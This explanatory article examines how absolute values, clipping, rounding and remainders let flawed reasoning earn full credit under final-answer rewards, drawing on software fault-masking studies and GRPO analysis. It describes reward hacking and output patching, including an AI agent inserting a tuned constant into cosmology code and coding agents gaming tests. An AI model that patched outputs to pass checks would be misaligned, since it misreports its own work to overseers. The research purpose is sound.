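# How output post-processing can hide flawed reasoning from reward and evaluation signals

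## Right answers from wrong working

People who train and test language models on mathematics and programming usually grade the work by its result. A checking program compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code and compares the output. This takes little effort and no judgement, but the working goes unchecked, and a solution's last step can hide the effect of an earlier mistake. That step may take an absolute value, clip a number to a permitted range, round it, or multiply it by a constant chosen to give the expected figure. A masked error is one that leaves no trace in the result, so the faulty solution scores as much as a correct one.

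For example, suppose a solver has to find the area between the line y = x and the parabola y = x² from x = 0 to x = 1. The line lies above the parabola there, so the area is the integral of x − x², which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If the solver subtracts in the wrong order and integrates x² − x, the result is −1/6. Areas cannot be negative, so the solver takes the absolute value and reports 1/6, which matches the reference answer.

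Now let the interval run from 0 to 2. The curves cross at x = 1, and the parabola is on top after that. The integral of x² − x over the whole interval is 8/3 − 2 = 2/3. This is already positive, so taking the absolute value changes nothing, and the solver reports 2/3, which looks plausible. The true area is 1, with 1/6 to the left of the crossing and 5/6 to the right. The integral counts the left piece as negative, so it gives 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3.

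OpenStax's *6.1 Areas between Curves* gives the standard rule as two theorems. If f(x) ≥ g(x) on the whole interval, the area is the integral of f − g. If the curves cross, the area is the integral of |f − g|, which in practice means splitting the interval at each crossing. The solver instead took the absolute value outside the integral, which gives the same answer when f − g keeps one sign, as it does on [0, 1]. So the step from −1/6 to 1/6 is not wrong in itself. A solver who first checked that the curves meet only at 0 and 1 could argue that the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction, and then drop it. "Areas are positive" is true, but it does not establish that the order of subtraction is the only reason for the minus sign.

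### When the last operation belongs to the method

Many good methods end by taking an absolute value. The shoelace formula finds the area of a polygon by going round its corners in order, adding up x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ for each pair of neighbouring corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and halving the total. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), this gives 6 going anticlockwise and −6 going clockwise. For every polygon whose sides do not cross, the sign depends only on the direction of travel, so taking the absolute value is a legitimate part of the method.

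The formula can fail when sides cross. Joining the corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in that order makes a bow tie of two triangles, each of area 1. The formula returns 0 instead of 2 because it counts one triangle as positive and the other as negative, and taking the absolute value at the end doesn't correct this. The same failure occurs in the calculus problem on [0, 2].

Clipping a negative result to zero is sometimes justified. Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so it cannot be negative. But programs often compute it as the difference between two sums, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen significant digits. When the numbers are all equal or nearly so, rounding can produce a result such as −1e-16. Setting this to zero brings it closer to the true variance, and the programmer can explain why. Rounding cannot explain a result of −3.2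 when the numbers are of modest size. An earlier line of the program is wrong, and clipping the result to zero replaces a visible error with a plausible number.

Rounding can also produce a large negative variance, though, so the cause can't be judged by size alone. For the four numbers 10⁹ + 4, 10⁹ + 7, 10⁹ + 13 and 10⁹ + 16, the sample variance is 30, but the shortcut formula, correctly coded in standard double precision, gives about −170.67. The sum of the squares is near 4 × 10¹⁸, where neighbouring representable numbers are 512 apart. Rounding makes the numerator −512 instead of 90, and dividing by 3 gives −170.67. Clipping is justified only if the negative value comes from rounding and the rounding error is negligible. Here, clipping would return 0 when the correct answer is 30.

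Working software often corrects impossible values without checking what caused them. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the code for Gaussian process regression (a method that predicts a value together with its uncertainty) calculates a variance by subtraction, and the result can be negative. Metzen, in *Source code for sklearn.gaussian_process._gpr*, attributes negative values to "numerical issues". The code sets them to zero and issues a warning, but it would treat −3.2 exactly as it treats −1e-16, so it does not check whether numerical issues are the cause. The warning tells a user that a variance came out negative, but a grader that compares only the returned numbers would miss it.

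These cases differ in whether the derivation justifies the operation for all valid inputs. It does for the shoelace formula, provided the polygon's sides do not cross, and for the clipped variance, within a stated bound on the rounding error. It does not for the solver's answer to the area problem, and the interval [0, 2] is a counterexample.

### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the working

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a hard question. This text, called the chain of thought, is the closest thing a grader has to a student's working, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer. When the answer is a program, the code is also part of the working.

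Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) grade the answer and the reasoning of each solution separately in *Right Is Not Enough*. The answer is correct if it matches the reference, and the reasoning is correct if and only if each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. They call a solution with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning a false positive. On a set of competition problems, only about half of the solutions with correct answers had reasoning that met this strict standard.

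Training on one of the two marks rather than the other makes a large difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. A final-answer reward, or outcome reward, depends only on whether the result matches the reference. A program can check this, so developers can use the reward on enormous numbers of mathematical and coding problems. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls it an essential component of training for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

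"Verifiable" here means that the answer can be checked, which doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is sound. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat every such reward as a lossy compression of what the developers want. Many different behaviours get the same score, so a fabricated argument may score as well as a valid proof.

A process reward scores the working, either alongside the result or instead of it. Some process rewards score each step separately. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, instead use a model that scores the whole solution against a rubric specific to the problem, partly because they think general step-by-step scoring can miss subtle fallacies. Under either scheme, the wrong subtraction in the area problem should lower the score if the grader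 notices it, even though 1/6 is right. But a grader that reads reasoning is slower and less reliable than one that compares two numbers.

Training software also clips rewards and gradients to keep updates from growing too large, but that clipping acts on the training signal rather than on a model's answer.

### Where the masking comes from

Errors can disappear in quite different ways, and it matters who or what removed them.

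Sometimes the question itself hides the error. Mang and colleagues sorted false positives by reading a model's solutions, and one of their categories, "Outcome Irrelevance", fits this description almost exactly. The model finds x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so it answers 5 and is right. The question requires the absolute value, so a perfect solution would take it too. The weakness is in the question, because its answer is the same whether or not the solver gets the sign right.

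Sometimes a right answer is luck. A solver who subtracts in the wrong order and then loses the minus sign while copying out the next line also arrives at 1/6, because the two errors cancel. A single bad rule can also give the right answer on some inputs. Mang and colleagues give the example of 16/64, where striking out the two sixes leaves 1/4, the correct value. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2.

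The remaining possibility is an output patch, in which the model has a wrong value and adds an operation or a constant to make it pass the check, without fixing the cause of the error. The absolute value in the area problem can be a patch, as can a clip applied to a variance of −3.2 or a tuned constant like the one an AI agent put into cosmology code. Neither the question nor any derivation calls for the addition. It comes from information about what the check will accept, either a general fact (areas are positive) or the reference value itself.

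It can be hard to tell whether a given solution was patched or follows from a mistaken belief. A solver who habitually puts absolute value signs around every area integral, before seeing any result, believes a false theorem and isn't patching an answer. The written solution may look identical to one in which the signs were added after seeing the result. A chain of thought sometimes preserves the order of those steps, but a finished program does not.

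### Which of these count as reward hacking

Reward hacking, in the broad sense, means scoring well on a training or evaluation signal without doing what its designers wanted the signal to measure. The first formal definition is broad in this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which training actually uses, with a true reward, which captures what people want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (two ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

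J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the average score under the proxy and J₂ the average score under the true reward. In words, the proxy prefers a policy that is really worse.

A final-answer reward can rank two models in the opposite order from a true reward that also requires sound working. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, all with sound working, and another answers 80 correctly but only 40 of them with sound working. The final-answer reward gives the second model a higher score, 80 to 60, while the true reward gives the first a higher score, 60 to 40. This can happen without either model finding an exploit or intending anything.

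Mang et al. and Guo et al. both take this view when they treat right answers with unsound working as a sign of reward hacking. So does *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that lists "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions" among its mechanisms. On this view, every kind of masking counts as reward hacking, including the lucky slip, as long as the solution receives full reward.

Other writers count only exploitation as reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that uses a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies it to systems that exploit bugs in scoring code or subvert the task's set-up. Two cancelling errors do not qualify under these definitions, because the solver used no loophole and could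 not repeat the result on purpose. Neither does a sign error that is hidden because the question asks for |x|. An output patch qualifies if the model added it to get a wrong value past the check, but it is an ordinary mistake if the model sincerely believed the operation was part of the method.

That condition is hard to verify. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers a practical version, in which a response is a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the experimenters remove it. If the loophole is a hint in the prompt, for instance, they swap in a wrong hint and see whether the model still succeeds. This works well when the experimenters planted the loophole themselves, but less well for masked errors. Changing the interval from [0, 1] to [0, 2] exposes the patched solution but may also expose the lucky one, so it shows that the working is unsound but not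 why the absolute value was there. Establishing the reason requires other evidence, such as a remark in the chain of thought about the expected value, or a constant with no source except the reference output.

The two camps differ mostly over what the true objective is, rather than over facts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues define reward hacking as a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0, and write that in mathematics matching the answer and the true objective nearly coincide, "leaving no loophole to exploit". Guo and colleagues see widespread reward hacking in the same kind of training. A false positive is a success if the aim is a correct answer to this problem, but a failure if the aim is a solver whose method will also work on the next problem, as with the answer of 2/3 on [0, 2]. The second aim is surely closer to why anyone trains a model on competition problems whose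 answers are already known. The introduction to *Countdown-Code* also names "reasoning correctness" as the true objective, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about loopholes.

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates exploiting a misspecified training reward from task gaming, which is cheating on a task as stated in the prompt. Whether a model has exploited its training reward depends on how that reward shaped it, but task gaming can be observed without knowing anything about the training. A model that picked up careless algebra because final-answer rewards never penalised it is an example of reward exploitation, while a coding agent that inserts a constant to satisfy a user's test is task gaming, however it was trained. The two often occur together, but task gaming can also have other causes,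 such as training on documents that describe reward hacking. An output patch in a deployed agent's code is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a final-answer reward taught the agent to write it.

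## Why absolute values, clipping and rounding hide errors

Software testers studied masked errors long before language models existed to solve competition problems. Their basic tool, the oracle test, runs a program and compares its output with a trusted reference output, much as a final-answer reward does with a model's answer. The test catches a fault only if the run executes the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value inside the program, and that value changes the output. An absolute value or a clip at the end of the program can prevent only the third condition.

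*Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) illustrates this with a two-line program. The intended version adds 2 to x and then, if the result is positive, replaces it with its remainder after division by 4. The faulty version multiplies x by 3 instead of adding 2. When x is 3, the first line gives 5 in the intended version and 9 in the faulty one, but both leave a remainder of 1, so the outputs agree. When x is −5, the first line gives −3 and −15. Neither is positive, so the program returns them unchanged and the test exposes the fault.

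Clark and Hierons say a collision occurs when a function sends two different values to the same output. A wrong value stays hidden only if it collides with the right value somewhere in the rest of the program. Adding 2 or multiplying by 3 never causes a collision, because different inputs always give different outputs. Many-to-one operations such as absolute value, clipping, rounding and remainder do cause collisions.

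### What testers call it

This has several names, which authors use inconsistently. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) uses "coincidental correctness" for any run that executes a fault and still gives the right output, and "failed error propagation" only for runs in which a wrong value arose and then disappeared before the output. Clark and Hierons call failed error propagation "fault masking".

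Coincidental correctness is broader than failed error propagation because it also includes cases where a faulty line produces the right value. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that finds the median of three numbers. One line copies y where it should copy x, which makes no difference when both are 3. They call this weak coincidental correctness. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 is similar, since an invalid step gives the correct value. Their strong coincidental correctness is the same as failed error propagation, and they note that most authors who write only "coincidental correctness" mean the strong form.

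Both are masked errors, but only failed error propagation needs a later operation to remove a wrong value.

### Measuring how much information an operation loses

Clark and Hierons measure the effect of collisions by the information that an operation destroys. The entropy of a quantity X, in bits, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all possible values. Roughly speaking, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a number drawn at random from eight equally likely ones has 3 bits. If a function f turns an input I into an output O, its squeeziness is

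S(f) = H(I) − H(O).

When all N inputs are equally likely, this becomes

S(f) = (1/N) Σ m log₂ m,

where the sum runs over the outputs and m is the number of inputs that lead to each one. Somebody who knows the output still needs log₂ m bits to work out which of those m inputs it came from, and the formula takes the average.

Suppose x is equally likely to be any whole number from −10 to 10. There are 21 values, so the entropy is log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. After taking the absolute value, an output of 7 could have come from 7 or −7, so one bit is lost. The same is true of every output except 0, so the average loss is 20/21, or about 0.95 bits. Clipping to the range from 0 to 10 doesn't change positive numbers, but it turns all eleven inputs from −10 through 0 into 0. The average loss is (11/21) × log₂ 11, or about 1.81 bits.

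An older measure, the domain-to-range ratio, divides the number of possible inputs by the number of possible outputs. It is 21/11, about 1.91, for both operations because it doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed among the outputs. It can also rank two functions in the opposite order from squeeziness. Clark and Hierons compare two functions on the numbers 0 to 15, one that merges seven inputs into one output and one that merges fourteen inputs in pairs into seven outputs. The first has the lower ratio, 1.6 against 1.78, but loses more information, 1.23 bits against 0.875.

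Clark and Hierons tested which measure tracks collisions better by generating random groupings of between 100,000 and 100 million inputs. For each grouping, they calculated the chance that two different inputs picked at random would collide. Squeeziness had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with this chance, while the domain-to-range ratio had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.89. They used no real programs and calculated all three quantities from the same group sizes, so a high correlation is not very surprising.

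Squeeziness also depends on the range of inputs, which makes it awkward for comparing programs. Taking the absolute value loses 0.95 of 4.39 bits on the integers from −10 to 10, but about 1 of 10.97 bits on the integers from −1000 to 1000. *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation* (Clark, Hierons and Patel, 2019) therefore proposes a normalised version, which divides the loss by the entropy of the input. The normalised loss is 22% for the narrow range and 9% for the wide one.

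### Which errors each operation hides

All of these measures are averages that don't account for the kind of mistake. For instance, the chance of a random collision is calculated as if the wrong value could be anything, but real mistakes follow patterns. A sign error turns 7 into −7, never into 3. Predicting whether an operation will hide a mistake requires knowing which wrong value the mistake produces.

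The table below shows how often each of four operations hides three common mistakes (flipping the sign, adding 1, and doubling) across the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The counts for sign errors and doubling leave out 0 because those mistakes do not change it. The remainder is always from 0 to 3.

| Operation | Bits lost | Domain-to-range ratio | Chance of a random collision | Sign errors hidden | Off-by-one errors hidden | Doublings hidden |
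|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.95 | 1.91 | 5% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 20 |
| Clip to 0–10 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 26% | 0 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 20 |
| Round to the nearest 5 | 2.11 | 4.20 | 17% | 4 of 20 | 17 of 21 | 4 of 20 |
| Remainder on division by 4 | 2.40 | 5.25 | 21% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 4 of 20 |

The amount of information an operation loses doesn't determine which errors it hides. Absolute value hides every sign error even though it loses the least information of the four operations. The remainder exposes every off-by-one error, despite losing the most. On average, clipping loses fewer bits than rounding but causes more random collisions, a possibility Clark and Hierons had pointed out.

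Absolute value hides an error only when the wrong value is exactly the negative of the right one. In the area problem, reversing the subtraction gives the negative of the correct area on the interval [0, 1], but not on [0, 2], because the curves cross inside that interval.

Clipping hides an error when the right value and the wrong value both lie at or beyond the same bound, no matter how far beyond it the wrong value is. If the right value lies inside the range, clipping a wrong value to the bound still gives a wrong answer. For example, a variance of −3.2 clipped to zero passes an oracle test only if the reference value is zero or close enough to zero for the test's tolerance. In the extreme case, a program's correct output is the same for every test input, as with some GPU programs in coding benchmarks, and a submission can pass without doing the intended computation.

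Rounding mostly hides small errors. If the values are spread evenly, rounding with step s hides an error of size e smaller than s with probability 1 − e/s. For an error of 1 and a step of 5, this is 80%, close to the 17 out of 21 in the table. A student who uses 22/7 for π to find the area of a circle of radius 10 gets 314.29 instead of 314.16, but both round to 314. Rounding to one decimal place would show the difference.

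In *FlipTracker*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in scientific computing. They flipped single bits in the memory of running programs to imitate hardware faults, then traced the resulting errors. One simulation program stored about sixteen significant digits but printed only seven, so errors in the later digits did not appear in the output. A sorting program discarded the last few bits of each number when choosing its bucket, so errors in those bits did not affect the choice. This helps engineers who worry about hardware faults, but a tester looking for faulty reasoning would want the errors to show. In one program, though, cutting the precision of some multiplications raised the share of runs with a flipped bit that still passed the final check only from 59% to 61%. Working on temporary copies of two arrays, and then overwriting the originals with them, raised it to 78%.

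A remainder hides an error only when the wrong value differs from the right one by a multiple of the divisor. Competition problems often ask for the remainder when a large count is divided by 1000. A solver who misses one case will get the wrong remainder, but if the true count is a multiple of 1000, the remainder is still correct after counting everything twice.

Another common format has the solver write the answer as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and report m + n. A program can easily check this whole number, but 3/4, 2/5 and 1/6 all give 7. There are 31 fractions between 0 and 1 in lowest terms with denominators up to 10, and adding the two parts loses about 1.2 of the 4.95 bits needed to identify one of them. The format completely hides the mistake of inverting the fraction, because n + m equals m + n. If the answer is a probability, the solver might notice that the inverted fraction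 is greater than 1, but a ratio of two lengths may give no such warning. Some other mistakes always change the sum when they change the answer. A solver who finds the probability that an event does not happen, instead of the probability that it does, gets (n − m)/n and reports 2n − m. This equals m + n only when the probability is 1/2, in which case both answers are the same. Doubling the fraction also changes the sum every time.

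These examples assume that the last operation is part of the question or the correct program. An absolute value or clip that a model adds to patch its output can hide errors in the same way, provided the right answer already lies in the permitted range. The patch would leave that answer unchanged, so the right and wrong values still produce the same output.

Unlike absolute values, clipping and rounding, multiplying by a tuned nonzero constant is one-to-one, so its squeeziness is zero and it cannot hide an error by losing information. It can still hide one because whoever chose the constant already knew the expected result or could test for it. On a new input, the constant will usually give a wrong answer unless the original mistake multiplied every result by the same factor.

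### How often programs hide faults

Most experiments on masking use seeded faults, which are small changes that a tool makes to working code, such as replacing < with ≤. In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* (2014), Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues ran 7.14 million test cases on 30 programs. On average, failed error propagation affected about one test in ten. Two of the five entropy-based measures they tried had a rank correlation of nearly 0.95 with the rate of masking. But they had complete information about both masking and entropy, which a tester would not normally have.

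Patel and colleagues tested whether the squeeziness of a whole program predicts masking, regardless of where the fault is. They seeded faults in 18 small C programs and ran each program on 5,000 random inputs. Squeeziness had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the rate of masking. The correlation was only slightly stronger, at 0.78, for a measure that needed more computation because it looked at the code after each fault and weighted values by how often they occurred. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple warning sign, but the programs totalled fewer than 700 lines, and the researchers had to leave out another 113 programs, many because their tool could not produce usable faults.

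Real bugs gave a rather different result. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from six Java projects and their fixes. They aimed to generate a thousand inputs for each faulty method (a named block of code that does one job). They then ran the faulty and fixed versions on the same inputs and compared the variables at matching points. Among 258,372 executions, they found none in which a wrong value arose inside the method but did not show outside it. The fault had a visible effect in 54% of executions, and they observed no wrong value in the rest. When they deliberately inserted faults into methods from the same projects, a wrong value arose inside the method but did not show outside it in about 3.75% of 889,375 executions.

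To explain the difference, Jahangirova and colleagues read the fixes. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed a return statement or added a branch that immediately returned or stopped with an error, so no later step could hide the mistake. They also suspect that Java's style of splitting work into short methods leaves few places for information to get lost. An earlier study they cite found masking in 78% of cases, but it covered only 12 real faults in one C program.

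Jahangirova and colleagues found more masking when they tested a complete program, the Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript code. They ran it on real JavaScript files, and in 60 of the 528 executions that reached a bug (11.4%), a wrong value did not show in the final output. That is three times the rate for seeded faults in single methods. The figure is not very solid, because all the executions come from 22 bugs in one project and a single bug accounts for 41 of the 60. Still, a higher rate makes sense, because a wrong value must pass through many more operations to reach the output of a whole program. A long mathematical solution that ends in one small number is probably closer to this case than to a short Java method.

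Abou Assi and colleagues studied the same collection of bugs but used the tests that came with it. They placed a check next to each bug to record whether the program had gone wrong at that point, then counted the tests that passed even though it had. They found 35,466 such tests and 930 tests that failed, a ratio of 38 to 1. The Closure Compiler accounts for most of the passing tests they counted, and without it the ratio is about 7 to 1.

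This seems to contradict the finding of no masking at all in single methods because the two teams measured different things. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible when the method finished. Abou Assi and colleagues checked only whether the test passed, so their count includes wrong values that survived to the end but that the test did not check. They also ran a smaller experiment on two other programs to find where the wrong values disappeared. In all 464 masked runs, the values disappeared after the faulty method had finished, which fits the other team's result.

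The masked runs in the Java projects also executed more remainder operations and conditional statements after the fault than the failing runs, as the theory would predict. But the masked runs contained more operations of every kind because they were longer, so the comparison cannot establish which operations hid the errors.

In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) distinguished wrong values that disappear from wrong values that nobody checks. They seeded 43,577 faults in ten Java projects and tracked more than 1.1 million test runs. In 85% to 93% of runs where a wrong value was present when the faulty method finished, that value or another visible difference it had caused was still present when the test ended. These figures exclude masking inside the method, because measurement began when the method ended. The tests still missed many of the surviving errors. In one project,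 about 75% of runs ended with something wrong in the program's state, but only 22% of runs failed. Similarly, in the area problem, −1/6 may still appear on the line above the answer, but the grader compares only the 1/6.

The type of fault also mattered. Changing a boundary, such as replacing < with ≤, produced a wrong value in 29% of runs, while reversing a condition did so in 80%. Du and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why earlier studies of Java programs reported rates of masking or coincidental correctness from 0 to 56.4%. A rate for language models would likewise depend on which mistakes they make and which operations their solutions end with.

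## Why a final-answer reward may not favour sound working

A masked error affects training if the next update makes the faulty working more likely, which depends on how the training method uses scores to change the model. One widely used method is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and each answer then gets an advantage

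A = (r − m) / d,

where m is the mean reward in the group and d is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the area problem. Two are sound and correct, two are correct only because of a masked error, and four are wrong. A final-answer reward gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, so m and d are both 0.5. Every correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. If the grader also gave 0 to the masked answers, m would fall to 0.25 and d to about 0.433, with these results:

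| Answers | Number | Advantage under a final-answer reward | Advantage if masked answers score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Masked and correct | 2 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.58 |

Under the final-answer reward, the update pushes the model equally hard towards masked and sound answers. Some versions of GRPO, such as the one in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.5, whether sound or masked.

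A correct answer is reinforced most strongly when correct answers are rare. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, even if a patch made it correct. If all eight answers have the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. *StructReward* (2026), which also uses groups of eight, leaves such groups out of the update.

GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. When a patched answer to the area problem earns +1, the update reinforces both the wrong subtraction and the absolute value that hid it. The update can reinforce nonsensical reasoning in the same way. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a GRPO-trained model that correctly finds 64, gets 203.5 on a faulty re-check, calls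 203.5 "way less than 64" and still answers 64.

### Comparing sound and unsound working

Let s be the chance that sound working gives a correct answer, u the chance that unsound working does, and p the share of answers with sound working. The mean reward is ps + (1 − p)u. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound working: (1 − p)(s − u)/d

unsound working: −p(s − u)/d.

A final-answer reward favours sound working only to the extent that s exceeds u. In the group of eight, two answers have sound working (p = 1/4) and both are correct (s = 1), while two of the six unsound answers are correct (u = 1/3). The average advantage is +1 for sound working and −1/3 for unsound working, because the two masked answers get +1 and the four wrong ones get −1. If the model learns to patch two of the four wrong answers, u rises to 2/3 and the average advantage for sound working drops to +0.58. If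 it patches all four, every answer earns a reward of 1 and sound working has no advantage.

The question also affects u. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the chance of a right choice after wrong reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and the model's systematic preferences among the options. Adding more wrong options reduces the part due to guessing. Accidental success is more likely when a question's last operation merges many values into a few, because there are fewer possible answers.

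Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar rule for graders that make mistakes. They define J as the chance that the grader accepts a good solution minus the chance that it accepts a bad one. If "good" means "sound", J is s − u. In their model of GRPO, bad solutions disappear when J is positive and become dominant when it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

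They conclude that as long as J stays positive, grading errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. This is reassuring if the grader accepts bad solutions at random. But a patch is a particular habit that may pass nearly every time, and u averages it with unsound working that nearly always fails.

### When a patch is easier than a repair

Under the strict definition of soundness, s is close to 1, because if every step follows, the answer can fail only for reasons such as a wrong reference or a formatting error. So u would rarely exceed s. But a model cannot guarantee sound working. It can either attempt a careful derivation, which may go wrong, or patch the value it already has.

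Suppose the model has reached −1/6 in the area problem. Dropping the minus sign takes one step and always gives the right answer when the curves do not cross. Finding the error and redoing the integral might take five steps. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, the repair succeeds only 59% of the time. Successful repairs count as sound and failed ones as unsound, so s is still 1, but dropping the sign earns more reward on average than attempting a repair.

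*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) formalises this comparison. Barzilai and colleagues model a chain of thought as a series of choices among operations the model already knows. For each choice, they take the model's chance of passing the final check if it makes that choice and divide it by its chance if it does not. They prove that training makes the choice more likely when this ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. For the patch in this example, the ratio is 1/0.59, or about 1.7. They also note that a later step can compensate for an incorrect one, as a patch does.

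A patch is easiest to find when the wrong value looks wrong. A negative area is clearly an error, and dropping the minus sign is an obvious patch, while the faulty line may be far back in the solution. The answer of 2/3 on the interval [0, 2] doesn't look wrong, so the model has no reason to patch it. A coding agent can often also tune a constant, because it can run a test repeatedly, but a model answering a mathematics question in one go normally cannot.

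The model's starting ability also matters, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces. If the model sometimes patches its answer to a hard question but never derives the answer properly, the patched answers are the only successes GRPO can reinforce.

### The case that training encourages correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed argument that a final-answer reward does favour sound working. They assume that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to lead to a correct answer (s > u in the notation above), and that groups are large and have rewards that are not all equal. From these assumptions they derive the two average advantages given above, positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning.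 They conclude that GRPO steadily increases the share of correct reasoning, even though the grader never checks the reasoning.

They assume s > u because they think pre-training on huge amounts of text has already taught the model a good deal of logic. They expect the gap to widen during training as s rises and u falls. Barzilai and colleagues also think that wrong steps usually reduce the chance of a right answer. They prove that if every correct step gives a large enough advantage, the number of updates needed to find the correct chain grows with the square of its length, rather than exponentially.

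To test their claim, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that ignores lucky answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. If a model makes N attempts and C of them are correct, the estimate is

Pass@K = 1 − (N − C choose K) / (N choose K).

CoT-Pass@K uses the same formula but replaces C with the number of attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. In the group of eight above, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 46%.

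The difference matters because, on Pass@K, a model without this training could match or even overtake a trained one if given enough attempts. This suggested that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. In the final version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with final-answer rewards. They tested both models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen2.5-32B caught up on Pass@K, but DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

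One of the untrained model's solutions shows why the two measures disagree. In a problem about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed its centre at the wrong point, but still got the right answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from early in training. In another test, they trained the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of that training. The model scored higher on new problems when the solutions came from later stages, and when they came from the fully trained model, it scored close to that model. This test does not depend on judgements of the reasoning, but it measures only final answers.

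The results have limits. The trained model's lead was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions. A smaller model that had first been trained on another model's solutions showed no clear gain at large K from further training in mathematics, even on CoT-Pass@K. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, checking each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues inspected some of its verdicts by hand. They acknowledge that the results could also mean that training taught the model to write solutions in which this judge finds no mistakes.

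*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) also reports fewer errors in individual reasoning steps after training, especially on problems that the original model had failed, but warns that steps can be coherent without forming a valid solution. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning would lead an outside checker to the same answer. It concludes that final-answer rewards alone do not guarantee either.

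### How masking weakens the argument

Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. A bias from pre-training, such as a habit of dropping inconvenient minus signs, may happen to give right answers, and training would then reinforce it. On questions where the habit always gives the right answer, u approaches s and the preference for sound working fades.

The model of Barzilai and colleagues shows how this could slow learning. In one version, each wrong step leaves the final answer unaffected with probability λ. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of updates, which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ). This number is five times as large if later operations hide 90% of errors rather than 50%.

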